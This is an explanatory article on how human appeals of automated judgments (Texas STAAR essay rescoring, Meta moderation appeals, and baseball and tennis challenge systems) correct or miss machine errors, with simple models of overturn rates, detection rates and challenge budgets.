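# Human appeal of automated judgments: how to design challenges that expose machine error

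## What is an appeal of an automated judgment, and what can it reveal?

An appeal of an automated judgment is a request for someone to review a machine's decision and change it if it is wrong. Students appeal the scores that computers give their essays, social media users appeal when a filter deletes their posts, and patients appeal when an insurer's software denies a claim. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. Challenges in professional sport, in which a player disputes an official's call, are similar. They are unusually useful for studying appeals because leagues count them and cameras often show what the right call was.

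### One essay score on appeal

Texas schoolchildren take a state exam called STAAR every year, and its reading tests include written answers. The Texas Education Agency first scores each answer with an automated engine, a program that imitates human graders, and then has people score at least a quarter of the answers as well. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that the engines learned from 3,000 essays that humans had already scored. Suppose the engine gives a Dallas third-grader's essay a low score, and the child's teachers think it deserved better.

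The engine is the first judge, the person or machine that makes the original judgment. The challenger is whoever may ask for a review, which in Texas means a parent or the school district. The trigger, which starts the review, is an online form. According to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, a district official selects "Re-Score a Test" and enters a purchase order number, because the state charges the district $50 if the score does not improve.

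That charge serves as a challenge budget, the limit on how many appeals, or how many failed appeals, a challenger may make. Texas sets a price, whereas a sports league would usually set a fixed number. Some challengers can afford the price less easily than others. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that Ben Jones, principal of a Dallas high school where most students come from low-income families, doubted that parents there would risk $50 on a second opinion and was glad that the district took the risk for them.

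A human grader, the reviewer, then rescores the essay. The standard of review is how sure the reviewer must be that the first judgment was wrong before changing it. Whatever standard the reviewer applies, Texas lets a score rise or stay the same but not fall. An appeal therefore can't correct an overgenerous score, and a district that appeals risks only the fee. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish the evidence needed to overturn a decision from the lesser evidence needed to get it reviewed, and note that the person judged bears the burden of spotting the error. Texas sets a very low bar for getting a review, because the district must provide a means of payment on the form but doesn't have to argue that the score is wrong.

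The last part of an appeal is the remedy. At Jones's school, the district submitted 59 students' tests for rescoring and 22 received higher scores, so seven students went from failing their English exam to passing it. Some of them will skip a remedial class, and one can stay in an athletics period with the basketball team.

Rescoring an essay shows whether the engine and a human grader agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. Chief Justice Scott Brister made this point in his opinion when the court ruled against a group of districts that had sued over computer scoring. Of roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas sent for rescoring in 2025, 85 percent came back higher, and in nearly 40 percent of cases the score rose by four points or more on a ten-point scale. These increases alone don't necessarily show how badly the engine performs.

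Figures from the following year support this caution. Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that Texas received 64,489 rescoring requests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier, and raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had originally given 58 percent of the raised scores and humans 42 percent. Humans do only about a quarter of the original scoring, so their scores were, if anything, overrepresented among those raised. A large number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence against the machine in particular. The figures also don't prove that humans are worse graders, since harder essays may be more likely to reach a human and districts choose which scores to appeal.

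### Correcting a case and finding the fault

Raising the third-grader's score doesn't change the engine. To catch a faulty engine, the agency compares its scores with human ones throughout the scoring window. If they diverge too far, the agency pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers. This check uses routine human scoring and would work even if nobody appealed. Correcting a judgment and learning how the machine fails are separate jobs, and an appeal system may do only one of them.

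Court systems often use one court to correct errors and another to develop the law. In the American state courts that *State Criminal Appeals Revealed* (2017) covers, a convicted defendant's first appeal mainly serves to correct errors, since it is typically the only chance at review. Top courts that can choose their cases do so largely to clarify or change the law, though they also correct the most egregious mistakes.

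In one case, appeals at Facebook did the first job well but did not do the second at all. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation at Facebook's owner, Meta, describes the case in its decision *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). A human reviewer had mistakenly added a cartoon of police officers beating someone to a "bank" of forbidden images. Software converts each banked image into a string of data and removes posts that match it, so the mistake caused a mass removal. Of the users who lost posts, 215 appealed and 210 won.

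Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could go on matching other people's posts. The run of successful appeals set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry, and Meta removed it only after the Board brought the case to its attention. The user whose case reached the Board had lost their appeal because the reviewer decided that the cartoon broke a different rule. Meta eventually concluded that it broke no rule and reversed all the remaining removals. The reviewers had therefore been wrong to reject the five failed appeals, an error rate of about one in 43 on a single unchanging image.

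Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes a mechanism aimed at this gap. An "appeals circuit breaker" suspends action on a cluster of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, provided that these make up a reasonable share of the total, until someone has reviewed the bank entry again. The mechanism needs very few appeals, but it does need someone to carry out that review, which is the step where the earlier system failed.

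Sometimes one appeal is enough to expose a fault in the software. Meta's software removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms as nudity, although the rules allow such images for raising awareness. The Board overturned the removal and recommended better automated detection of images with text laid over them, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. The reviewer in this case asked why the software had made the mistake. None of the 210 successful appeals about the cartoon had led anyone to answer that question.

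### Who checks whom

In Texas and at Facebook, a human checks a machine, but in the best-measured appeals a machine checks a human. This difference affects what we can learn from those appeals.

When a baseball batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate decides whether it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above the plate. A pitch in the zone is a strike, and a pitch outside it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

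In tennis, a player loses the point if their shot lands outside the court without touching a line. The ruling on where the ball bounced is called the line call, and traditionally an official at the edge of the court makes it by eye.

Tennis and baseball both built challenges around Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. A tennis player who disputes a line call can ask for Hawk-Eye's reconstruction of the bounce, which decides the call. Baseball's equivalent is the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), which MLB (2025), the North American major league, announced for all its games from 2026. To challenge a call, the batter, pitcher or catcher must tap his hat or helmet at once, without help from the bench. The scoreboard shows the result, based on tracking by twelve cameras, about 15 seconds later. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

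ABS is convenient for research because its rules define the right answer in terms the cameras can measure. The strike zone is a rectangle 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5 percent of the batter's height and its bottom at 27 percent, and a pitch that touches any part of it is a strike. Apart from small tracking errors, the system can hardly be wrong when it reviews a call. The right score for an essay can't be measured this way, so when a human reviews a machine's score, the reviewer's reliability is another unknown, and perhaps the most important one.

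Some findings from sport may therefore apply to appeals against machines, such as which calls people choose to challenge and how a limit on challenges changes their choices. Even these need care, because a catcher sees the pitch from a few feet away, while a rejected loan applicant may see only the rejection. Findings that depend on a nearly perfect reviewer need to be measured again before they are applied to machines.

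### What appeals do to the number of errors

A short formula covers both directions. Let e be the share of judgments that the first judge gets wrong. Challengers appeal a share c1 of the wrong judgments and a share c0 of the right ones. The reviewer corrects a wrong judgment with probability r. With probability f the reviewer changes a right judgment into a wrong one, a mistake known as a wrongful reversal. The share of judgments still wrong once the appeals are over is

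error after appeal = e − e·c1·r + (1 − e)·c0·f

The middle term represents wrong judgments that someone appealed and the reviewer corrected. The last term represents the damage appeals cause.

If an automated system makes 10,000 judgments with an error rate of 5 percent, 500 are wrong and 9,500 are right. Challengers who are fairly good at picking their cases might appeal 40 percent of the wrong judgments but only 2 percent of the right ones, giving the reviewer 200 well-founded appeals and 190 unfounded ones. If the reviewer corrects 90 percent of the appealed errors and wrongly reverses 5 percent of the appealed judgments that were right, the process removes 180 errors and adds about 10, reducing the total by about a third, to 330.

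Now give the same challengers and the same reviewer a much better machine, one that errs once in a thousand judgments.

| Per 10,000 judgments | Error rate 5% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before appeal | 500 | 10 |
| Wrong judgments appealed | 200 | 4 |
| Errors corrected | 180 | 3.6 |
| Right judgments appealed | 190 | 199.8 |
| Wrongful reversals | 9.5 | 10 |
| Wrong after appeal | 329.5 | 16.4 |
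| Overturn rate | 49% | 7% |
| Detection rate | 36% | 36% |

Although nobody has become careless, errors rise from 10 to about 16 because the machine now makes so few mistakes that nearly all the appeals concern correct judgments. A reviewer who wrongly overturns one in twenty of those adds more errors than the four well-founded appeals can remove.

Appeals reduce the number of errors only when e·c1·r is larger than (1 − e)·c0·f. With these appeal rates and this reviewer, the break-even error rate is about 0.28 percent, or 28 wrong judgments in 10,000. A more careful reviewer would lower that rate. If f were 1 percent, appeals against the better machine would reduce its errors from 10 to about 8. The risk that appeals add errors is serious when a fallible human reviews a very accurate machine, but it barely arises in baseball, where f is close to zero.

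The formula makes two simplifications. It counts all errors equally, though in practice some are often worse than others. Under the Texas rule, a wrongful reversal gives a student points the essay didn't earn, which many people would mind less than a student failing unfairly, so an appeal system that increases the total number of errors might still be worth having. The formula also keeps the error rate e fixed, which assumes that the possibility of appeal doesn't affect the first judge. Chopard, Fain and Roussey (2017) modeled courts in which the trial judge's effort responds to the appeals process, and found that appeals do not always make decisions more accurate.

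### Why the overturn rate misleads

The figures in the table's last two rows are the easiest to confuse. The overturn rate is the share of appealed judgments that the reviewer changes. Organizations tend to publish this rate, and MLB's *ABS Dashboard* displays it prominently, at about half of all challenges. The detection rate is the share of all wrong judgments, including those nobody appealed, that appeals correct. In the notation above, it is c1 multiplied by r.

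An overturn rate alone measures neither the machine's accuracy nor the appeal system's success. If only a tenth as many people appealed in the earlier example of a machine that errs 5 percent of the time, with the same mix of right and wrong judgments, the reviewer would hear 39 appeals instead of 390 and still overturn 49 percent of them. But the detection rate would drop from 36 percent to 3.6 percent, and about 480 of the 500 errors would go uncorrected. A machine with an error rate of only 1 percent would also produce a 49 percent overturn rate if people appealed 0.38 percent of its right judgments instead of 2 percent.

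The Texas figures show this pattern. In July 2025, with some requests still pending, 28 percent of that year's rescoring requests had led to a change. In 2026 the proportion was about 21 percent, but the number of raised scores had doubled because districts requested three times as many reviews. These figures do not establish that the appeal system got worse or that the scoring engine improved, though the overturn rate alone could suggest either.

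Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors appeals failed to reveal. At Facebook, the overturn rate for the cartoon was 98 percent, but Meta barred the Board from disclosing how many posts the software had removed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 210 restored posts were most of the total or a small fraction of it. Appeals can miss many errors. In Texas, about 27,200 students gained extra credit after a manual rescoring in September 2026, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). That is twice the number of scores that appeals had raised in the spring, and the rescoring came out of the state's own annual review. In a report by Texas Public Radio (2026), an agency spokesperson said the engine had graded none of those answers. The usual way to estimate how many errors appeals miss is a random audit,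 which reviews randomly chosen judgments whether or not anyone appealed them.

Appeal counts can still support a more modest inference about the minimum number of wrongful removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, treats the number of successful appeals as this minimum because the platform has conceded that each of those removals was wrong. In the paper's invented example, a platform promises that no more than 3 percent of its removals will be wrong, removes a million posts, and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. The platform has broken its promise regardless of who appealed, unless more than 36 percent of the reversals were themselves unjustified.

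That last condition matters most where the machine is very accurate. In the 0.1 percent column above, the reviewer overturns between 13 and 14 judgments although the machine made only ten errors. About three-quarters of those reversals are wrongful, so the raw count is not a lower bound on the machine's errors until someone subtracts them. A low count doesn't show that the machine makes few errors either because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a platform can reduce its successful appeals by granting fewer of them, without correcting any wrongful removals.

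## Which errors do challengers find, and which do they miss?

In baseball, researchers can count the errors that appeals miss, because cameras track every pitch, challenged or not. During the first major-league season of ABS challenges, in 2026, players won back about a third of the runs that wrong calls cost their teams. Most of the misses seem to have happened because it is hard to see where the ball crossed the plate, though players also passed up challenges they had good reason to make.

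A player may challenge only a call that went against his side, so batters challenge strikes and pitchers or catchers challenge balls. MLB guarantees every team a challenge in each extra inning, even if it has lost both of its original two.

Players made 10,557 challenges over the regular season, or 4.35 a game, and ABS overturned the umpire's call in 5,686 of them (54 percent), according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59 percent of their challenges, batters 49 percent, and pitchers, who seldom challenged, 40 percent.

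### How many of the errors players corrected

In 2025, the last season without challenges, umpires got 92.83 percent of ball and strike calls right, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. The 2026 records in *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) contain about 146 reviewable calls per game, so umpires as accurate as those of 2025 would make ten or eleven mistakes. Players corrected 2.3 per game, a little over a fifth of that number. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that umpires made fewer mistakes near the edges of the zone in 2026, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

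Some wrong calls matter much more than others, so Pipping-Gamón and colleagues valued each one by the average number of runs that correcting it would be worth. Turning a first-pitch strike into a ball with two out and nobody on base is worth about 0.03 runs, while turning a third strike into a walk that loads the bases is worth 0.78. In the 983 games played after the mid-July break, the two teams lost a combined 1.347 runs a game to wrong calls, and players won back 0.452 of them, or 34 percent. Batters recovered only 26 percent of the runs they lost to wrong strikes, while fielders recovered 42 percent of the runs they lost to wrong balls. The two kinds of error were about equally damaging, so batters did worse because they found fewer.

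A challenger can have a high overturn rate but a low detection rate. Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto won 81 percent of his challenges, the best record among catchers who made at least 75. But he challenged only 27 percent of the wrong calls he could have overturned, according to Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, which rated him the least valuable challenger of any catcher because he was so cautious. Bryce Harper successfully challenged 66 percent of the wrongly called strikes he could have overturned, the highest share among hitters with at least ten challenges.

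### Players challenge when the call matters most

*There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026), an article on MLB's website, reports that players in Triple-A, one level below the majors, used ABS to challenge about 3 percent of eligible calls in 2025. For pitches at the edges of the zone, the rate was under 7 percent. Most calls are right, so the low rate alone doesn't show that players missed many errors, and the article's breakdown by situation is more informative.

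The count is a batter's tally of balls and strikes. On a full count, three balls and two strikes, the next call ends his turn either way. Triple-A batters challenged 4.8 percent of called strikes overall, 20 percent when they had two strikes against them and 25 percent on full counts. They won 45 percent of their challenges overall, but only 36 percent with two strikes and 34 percent on full counts. On other counts they won 51 percent.

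Major-league players behaved similarly. The table groups the results by count for the season's first 1,068 games, using figures from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

| Who challenged, and when | Challenges | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Batters with two strikes | 700 | 40% |
| Batters with fewer than two strikes | 1,364 | 51% |
| Fielders with three balls | 331 | 43% |
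| Fielders with fewer than three balls | 2,057 | 61% |

Both sides' challenges failed more often when the disputed call would end the batter's turn in the other side's favor. Lee and colleagues confirmed that umpires call a larger strike zone when the batter has three balls and no strikes than when he has two strikes and no balls, so undeserved strikes should be easier to find when the batter is ahead. Batters won 63 percent of their challenges when they had at least one ball and no strikes, but they made only 302 such challenges, less than half as many as they made with two strikes.

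This preference isn't necessarily a mistake. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* treats a lost challenge as a loss of 0.2 runs for the team, so a player should challenge when his chance of being right exceeds 0.2 / (0.2 + G), where G is the number of runs the correction would bring. That threshold is 40 percent for a correction worth 0.3 runs and 20 percent for one worth 0.8. A player who followed this rule would lose more of his challenges in important situations and still help his team.

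Emotion may push players further than the rule allows. The article on the Triple-A season describes batters as more desperate to reverse a third strike because it ends their turn, whereas a pitcher who gives up a walk moves on to the next batter. Full counts offer a partial test, since reversing the call is worth the same number of runs to either team. Triple-A fielders challenged 4.8 percent of full-count balls, compared with 25 percent for batters. This supports the article's explanation, although many of those balls were probably too far outside to be worth challenging. In the majors, batters made 213 full-count challenges and won 37 percent, while fielders made 197 and won 40 percent. If the batter's personal frustration were the main cause, fielders should have kept more of their usual advantage. The stakes seem to affect both sides, but these figures can't separate calculation from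 emotion.

Leverage, a measure of how much one play can swing the game, affected overturn rates less than the count did. In Baseball Reference's data, the rates varied between 51 and 57 percent with no clear trend, except in the highest-leverage moments, when they fell to 46.5 percent.

Players challenged slightly more often in the playoffs than in the regular season, and they won more often. Blum (2026), in *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*, reported 121 challenges in the first 25 playoff games (4.8 a game). Players won 71 of them (59 percent), with batters winning 29 of 51 (57 percent). With so few challenges, the improvements could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that higher stakes made players reckless.

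Players also challenge more freely as the game goes on. In Triple-A, the challenge rate rose from 2.1 percent in the first inning to nearly 5 percent in the ninth, and the rate for batters rose from 3.5 to 8 percent. Fielders won nearly two-thirds of their challenges in the first inning and stayed well above half until late in the game. Batters won around 45 percent through the first eight innings and did worse in the ninth. In the early 2026 major-league data, the combined overturn rate for batters and fielders fell from 61 percent in the first inning to 41 percent in the ninth.

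An unused challenge is worth nothing once the game ends, so players have less reason to save one in the late innings. One Triple-A batter, whose team was four runs behind in the ninth inning, challenged a strike on a pitch that was eight inches inside the zone. A fall in the overturn rate during a game may therefore reflect weaker challenges rather than better umpiring.

### How often a wrong call draws a challenge

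Lee and colleagues also examined the calls that players let stand. Using data up to August 24, they restored the umpire's original call wherever ABS had changed it, then kept only the pitches on which the side the call went against still had a challenge available. Players challenged 7,381 of these 146,725 pitches, or about 5 percent.

For each opportunity, the researchers measured the pitch's distance from the edge of the zone, counting it as positive if ABS would have overturned the call. They then calculated how often players challenged in each 0.3-inch band. In the bands where the call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged roughly 19 to 30 percent of the calls, and fielders roughly 31 to 65 percent. A baseball is about three inches across, so players were often accepting calls that were wrong by a third of a ball or more. The researchers excluded teams with no challenges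 left, so running out of challenges can't explain these misses.

The team then asked whether players respond to the pitch's true position or to what they can tell about it. They built two statistical models of the chance that ABS would overturn a call, one that included the pitch's exact position relative to the zone and one that used only information available when the player had to decide. To compare them fairly, the researchers fitted both models to earlier months and used them to predict the next month.

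The challenge rate followed the estimated chance of an overturn much more closely when the estimate came from observable information than when it came from exact geometry. Over the middle of the range, the challenge rate varied by about 21 percentage points with the estimate from observable information, but by only about 6 points with the estimate from exact geometry. Even when the observable information strongly favored a challenge, players often didn't make one, so a lack of information can't account for every miss.

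This comparison is suggestive, but the gap supports only limited conclusions. ABS rules on geometry alone, so a model that includes the geometry should be nearly certain about all pitches except those very close to the edge. Probably no player could tell apart the pitches in the middle of that model's range. Challenges rose steadily as calls became more wrong, which shows that players do detect some of the difference when it is large enough to see.

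### Why players let wrong calls stand

A player may let a wrong call stand because he had a poor view of the pitch, because the call didn't matter much, or because he wanted to save the challenge for later. The data allow a rough test of all three explanations.

A poor view could explain why success rates differ by position. Catchers, who crouch behind the plate with nearly the same view as the umpire, had the highest success rate, and pitchers, who stand farthest away, had the lowest. The catchers' advantage did not carry over to batting in Triple-A, as it should have if it came from knowing the strike zone. Catchers at bat challenged less than players at any other position, and among players who field a position they were right least often. This is only one minor-league season, but it suggests that catchers benefit more from their view of the pitch than from their knowledge of the zone.

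Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimated how precisely batters and fielders judge pitches by measuring how sharply the chance of a challenge rises as a call becomes more wrong. A sharper rise implies more precise judgment. After adjusting for the count, the inning, the score, the value of the call and the number of challenges left, they found a typical error of 2.9 inches for batters and 1.8 inches for fielders. If all of this error came from eyesight, a batter would see a call that was two inches wrong as correct about a quarter of the time, and a fielder about one time in seven. The data can't separate errors in seeing the pitch from errors in acting on what the player saw, so these figures overstate the visual error if players also hesitate or challenge on impulse.

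A player with an imprecise view also has good reason to doubt himself. In the first inning of a game against the Dodgers, Starling Marte of Kansas City took a called third strike on a full count with two out and two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch about 2.4 inches outside the zone, but Marte didn't challenge. According to the researchers' model, even a batter who saw the pitch exactly where it was should have given only a 39 percent chance that the call was wrong, because most called strikes are right and an impression that may be off by nearly three inches is weak evidence against the umpire.

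Even if a poor view left Marte unsure, 39 percent was high enough to justify a challenge. Overturning the call would have been worth 0.78 runs, and the model's threshold for recommending a challenge was 10 percent.

Low stakes explain only some of the wrong calls that players miss. If players ignored only trivial errors, they would recover most of the runs at stake even while missing most of the wrong calls. They recovered 34 percent of the runs and, by my rough count, corrected a little over a fifth of the wrong calls.

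 That suggests some preference for the errors that matter, but two-thirds of the value still went uncorrected.

Players challenge more freely as the game nears its end, which shows that they save challenges for later. But the number of challenges a team has left matters little. When Lee and colleagues compared calls with the same observable chance of an overturn, teams with one challenge left behaved much like teams with two, and held back noticeably more only when an overturn already looked likely. Similarly, in early-season figures from Baseball Reference, teams down to their last challenge won 58 percent of their challenges in the first seven innings and teams with two left won 57 percent, so the threat of running out did not make them much choosier. The difference was larger in the last two regular innings, when teams with one challenge left won 49 percent and teams with two won 40 percent.

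In 35 percent of cases, a team made at most one challenge in the whole game, so it finished with at least one left. Running out of challenges doesn't seem to explain much of what fielders missed. Baseball Savant counts a missed opportunity only when the team still had a challenge, and on that basis catchers recovered an average of 40 percent of the runs available to them. Fielders recovered a similar share, 42 percent, when Pipping-Gamón and colleagues counted every pitch wrongly called a ball, including those called after a team had run out.

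Better strategy would help only modestly. The best policy that Pipping-Gamón and colleagues could devise for players with the same imprecise judgment would have recovered about 40 percent of the runs. In their model, most of the remaining loss comes from players misjudging pitches, which supports the view that seeing the pitch is the main difficulty.

Players may also struggle to improve because they learn little from the challenges they don't make. ABS displays a ruling only when someone challenges, so a batter who accepts a wrong strike call isn't corrected immediately. Lee and colleagues note that the rulings players do see come from an unrepresentative set of pitches, those where someone already suspected an error. Still, challenges rose from about 4.2 a game before the July break to 4.6 after it, while the overturn rate rose from about 53 to 55 percent. Players may have been learning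 that they could risk more challenges.

### When the person judged cannot see the evidence

If appeals depend on what the challenger can observe, people judged by a machine will tend to find the errors that leave a visible sign. A patient whose insurer's software denies a claim can notice that the insurer recorded the wrong diagnosis, but can't easily tell that the software gave too little weight to the right one. A weighting error like this could affect thousands of decisions and lead to few appeals.

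Marte's reasons for doubt would apply even more strongly to a very accurate machine. Suppose a wrong decision is ten times as likely as a right one to strike someone as wrong. If the machine errs in 5 percent of cases, someone who thinks a decision is wrong has about a 34 percent chance of being right. If it errs once in a thousand cases, the chance is about 1 percent. A sensible person might then let a wrong decision stand unless the stakes were high, so appeals could become a poorer guide to the machine's errors as those errors became rarer.

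People are probably also more likely to challenge a machine's judgment when the stakes are high, as they are with a human's, because the incentive depends on what they stand to gain. A student left just short of a pass by a scoring error has more reason to appeal than one whose result is unaffected by an equally large error. Appeals would then overrepresent errors near the pass mark, even if the scoring engine made just as many elsewhere.

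In baseball, unlike in most automated decisions, every wrong call hurts someone who is entitled to challenge it. If only batters could challenge, nobody would correct a strike wrongly called a ball. Insurance patients have no reason to appeal a payment made by mistake, and Texas schools have no reason to appeal a score that is too high. Errors that favor the person or school judged will therefore rarely appear in such appeal records, however well people choose their cases.

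Ordinary people might find a larger or smaller share of the errors that hurt them than ballplayers do. Players judge pitches professionally every day and know that the reviewer is almost always right, but they must decide within moments and without advice. A patient may have weeks to gather records and ask a doctor for help, so the baseball percentages can't serve as estimates for insurance or schools. Even in baseball, though, expert challengers with a direct view of the event and a nearly perfect reviewer leave most of the damage from wrong calls uncorrected. An organization therefore has no good reason to count a decision as correct merely because nobody appealed it.

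## How many challenges should each party have?

A limit on challenges affects players well before they reach it. A baseball team that loses a challenge in the first inning has one fewer for the rest of the game, so a player who suspects a wrong call must decide whether correcting it is worth risking a challenge. The right number of challenges therefore depends on how people ration them as well as how often they run out.

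### When a challenge is worth the risk

Let q be the probability that a challenge succeeds and G the number of runs that correcting the call would bring. A successful challenge uses up nothing, but a failed one costs L, the runs that the team could have expected to win back later with the challenge it has just lost. A player should challenge when the average gain exceeds the average loss:

qG > (1 − q)L

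Adding qL to both sides and dividing by G + L gives the lowest chance of success that justifies a challenge:

q > L / (G + L)

Baseball Savant's version of this rule sets L at 0.2 runs throughout the game. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimated L separately for each stage of a game and illustrated this with two first-inning calls: the third strike that Starling Marte did not challenge, and a first-pitch strike against Nathaniel Lowe of Cincinnati with two out and nobody on base. Both teams still had two challenges.

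| | Marte | Lowe |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a correction (G) | 0.782 runs | 0.032 runs |
| Future cost of failure (L) | 0.090 runs | 0.085 runs |
| Threshold, L / (G + L) | 10.3% | 72.6% |
| What the player did | Let the call stand | Challenged and won |
| Simulated impressions that justify a challenge | 95.2% | 0.8% |

Losing a challenge would have hurt the two teams about equally, but Marte had far more to gain from winning one. For the last row, the researchers simulated how a batter with typically imprecise judgment might see each pitch, and counted how often he would be confident enough to challenge. Lowe may have had an unusually clear view, but a batter who challenged whenever a first pitch looked slightly outside would lose his team more than he gained for it, even though he would sometimes be right.

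### Putting a price on a lost challenge

L is hard to estimate because it depends on calls that haven't happened yet and on whether the team would challenge them. That decision depends in turn on how much losing a challenge would hurt the team at that point. Dynamic programming, a method for solving sequences of decisions, avoids this circularity by starting at the end of the game and working backward.

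In a hypothetical game, one call in ten looks suspicious to the player, and half of those suspicious calls are wrong. Correcting a wrong call is worth 0.2 runs, and the team has one challenge left. The player has no reason to save the challenge on the final call, so they use it if that call looks suspicious. Before that call, the challenge is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.01 runs.

One call earlier, a failed challenge would forfeit that 0.01, so challenging a suspicious call gains 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.095 runs on average. Only one call in ten is suspicious, so this adds 0.0095 to the 0.01, making the challenge worth 0.0195 runs with two calls left. Repeating the calculation for earlier calls gives a value of 0.08 runs with ten calls left and 0.16 with thirty. If the team had two challenges and ten calls left, losing one would lower its expected total by only 0.017 runs, because the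 lost challenge matters only if the team would also lose the other.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues followed the same logic with real data. They used 1,442 games played before the mid-July break to estimate how often each stage of a game leads to another call against the team and how much correcting that call would be worth. They combined these estimates with their model of players' judgment, which gives the range of q a player is likely to face. Extra innings have no fixed final call to start from, so they first set the value of every challenge to zero and then recalculated until the values stopped changing.

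In the first inning with nobody out, a home batter who could gain 0.10 runs needs a 47 percent chance of success to justify a challenge if his team has two left, and 61 percent if it has one. Those thresholds imply that the challenge he risks losing is worth about 0.09 runs later in the game in the first case and 0.16 in the second. Both values shrink as the game goes on. A team uses the same challenges for batting and fielding, so a batter who loses one leaves his catcher with fewer.

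### Better choices recover more runs but few extra errors

The researchers then tested this policy on the 983 games played after the break, without adjusting it to fit those games. They compared it with what players did and with an imaginary player who knew exactly where every pitch crossed the plate.

| Per game, both teams combined | Players' decisions | Policy | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
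| Runs recovered | 0.452 | 0.536 | 1.347 |
| Challenges | 4.59 | 6.14 | |
| Overturn rate | 54.7% | 43.8% | 100% |
| Successful challenges | 2.51 | 2.69 | |
| Failed challenges | 2.08 | 3.45 | 0 |
| Runs per successful challenge | 0.180 | 0.199 | |

The policy recovered 18.5 percent more runs than the players did, with a lower overturn rate. Batters accounted for nearly three-quarters of the improvement. Following the policy helps a team win games, but makes it only slightly better at finding the umpire's mistakes. The number of corrected errors rose by only 7 percent, and more than half of the extra runs came from correcting more valuable calls.

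The last column shows that a player with perfect knowledge can correct every harmful error in the game with a budget of two, because he never loses a challenge. The limit matters for real players because they are unsure which judgments are wrong.

These gains come from a replay of recorded calls. A corrected call would change the pitches that follow it, so the results don't show how the final scores would have differed. Nobody measured what players saw, so the researchers simulated it. They also assumed that players would follow the policy exactly when deciding in the moment. The 95 percent interval for the improvement, 0.065 to 0.103 runs a game, covers variation between games but not mistakes in the model. The policy also gives every run the same weight, though a run matters much more in a tied game than in a rout.

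### Tennis players also challenge too little

Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues (2012) had applied the same rule to men's tennis in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis*, using the chance of winning the match instead of runs. They studied 2,008 challenges from 2006 to 2008, when most of the tournaments allowed two failed challenges per set. Hawk-Eye overturned 38 percent of the challenged calls.

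The data did not include the calls that players let stand, so the evidence comes from success rates. When players challenge more freely, they take on weaker cases and win a smaller share of them. The results fit the threshold rule. Players won 39 percent of their challenges in ordinary games but 27 percent in tiebreaks, which decide a tied set. They won 56 percent when one player led a game 40–0, where a single point matters little, and 33 percent when the score was 40–40. Players also took more risks with two challenges left than with one.

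The researchers estimated that the right to challenge raised a player's chance of winning a match by 1.55 percentage points, about 97 percent of what the best strategy would have achieved. Under other assumptions, that share ranged from 89 to nearly 100 percent. Players challenged too rarely, but this reduced their chance of winning only slightly. They would also have done quite well by challenging every close call until they ran out of challenges, which suggests that saving a challenge for later has little value in tennis.

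On the same kind of measure, baseball players recovered 84 percent of what the policy would have. This doesn't show that tennis players choose better, because the tennis estimate depends on an assumption about how often close calls are wrong, which the researchers based on 37 challenges at points where the player would otherwise have lost the set. Both percentages compare players with the best use of their own imperfect judgment, so neither is the share of wrong calls that players caught.

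In both sports, the reluctance to challenge may be partly social. Abramitzky and colleagues noted that commentators and crowds mock bad challenges, and that players who were ahead in the match seemed to challenge less. Petriello (2026), in *Are players challenging enough ABS calls?*, described Seattle's Cal Raleigh accepting a wrong third strike in the eighth inning, with his team a run behind and both challenges unused. Raleigh later said of his team that "nobody wants to be selfish." Allowing more challenges wouldn't remove that kind of social pressure.

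Giving each party the same number of challenges doesn't ensure equal use either. In George Mather's study of tennis challenges, one top-ten player made seven challenges in 15 tournaments while another made 52 (University of Sussex, 2008).

### Limiting failures rather than requests

Baseball and tennis limit the number of failed challenges, so players can make more challenges when the official makes more mistakes. If a team may fail b times and a share p of its challenges succeed, it can make b / (1 − p) challenges on average before running out. With two failures allowed, a team can make an average of 4.3 challenges at the major-league overturn rate of 54 percent, but 2.2 against a machine so accurate that only 7 percent of appeals succeed.

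Teams often use this flexibility. Baseball Reference's counts for the season's first 1,068 games imply that about a quarter of all challenges were a team's third or later of the game. A strict limit of two challenges would have prevented nearly all of those.

MLB has also varied the number of failures allowed. In June 2024 it cut the limit from three to two in the International League, one of Triple-A's two leagues, while the Pacific Coast League kept three. ESPN's *ABS challenge system set to fully be used in Triple-A* reported that MLB made the cut because almost 40 percent of Triple-A games had more than six challenges, which was more than most fans wanted. According to NBC Sports Bay Area (2024), 47 percent of challenges had succeeded that year. At that rate, two teams could expect to make about 7.5 challenges before both ran out, down from about 11 under the old limit.

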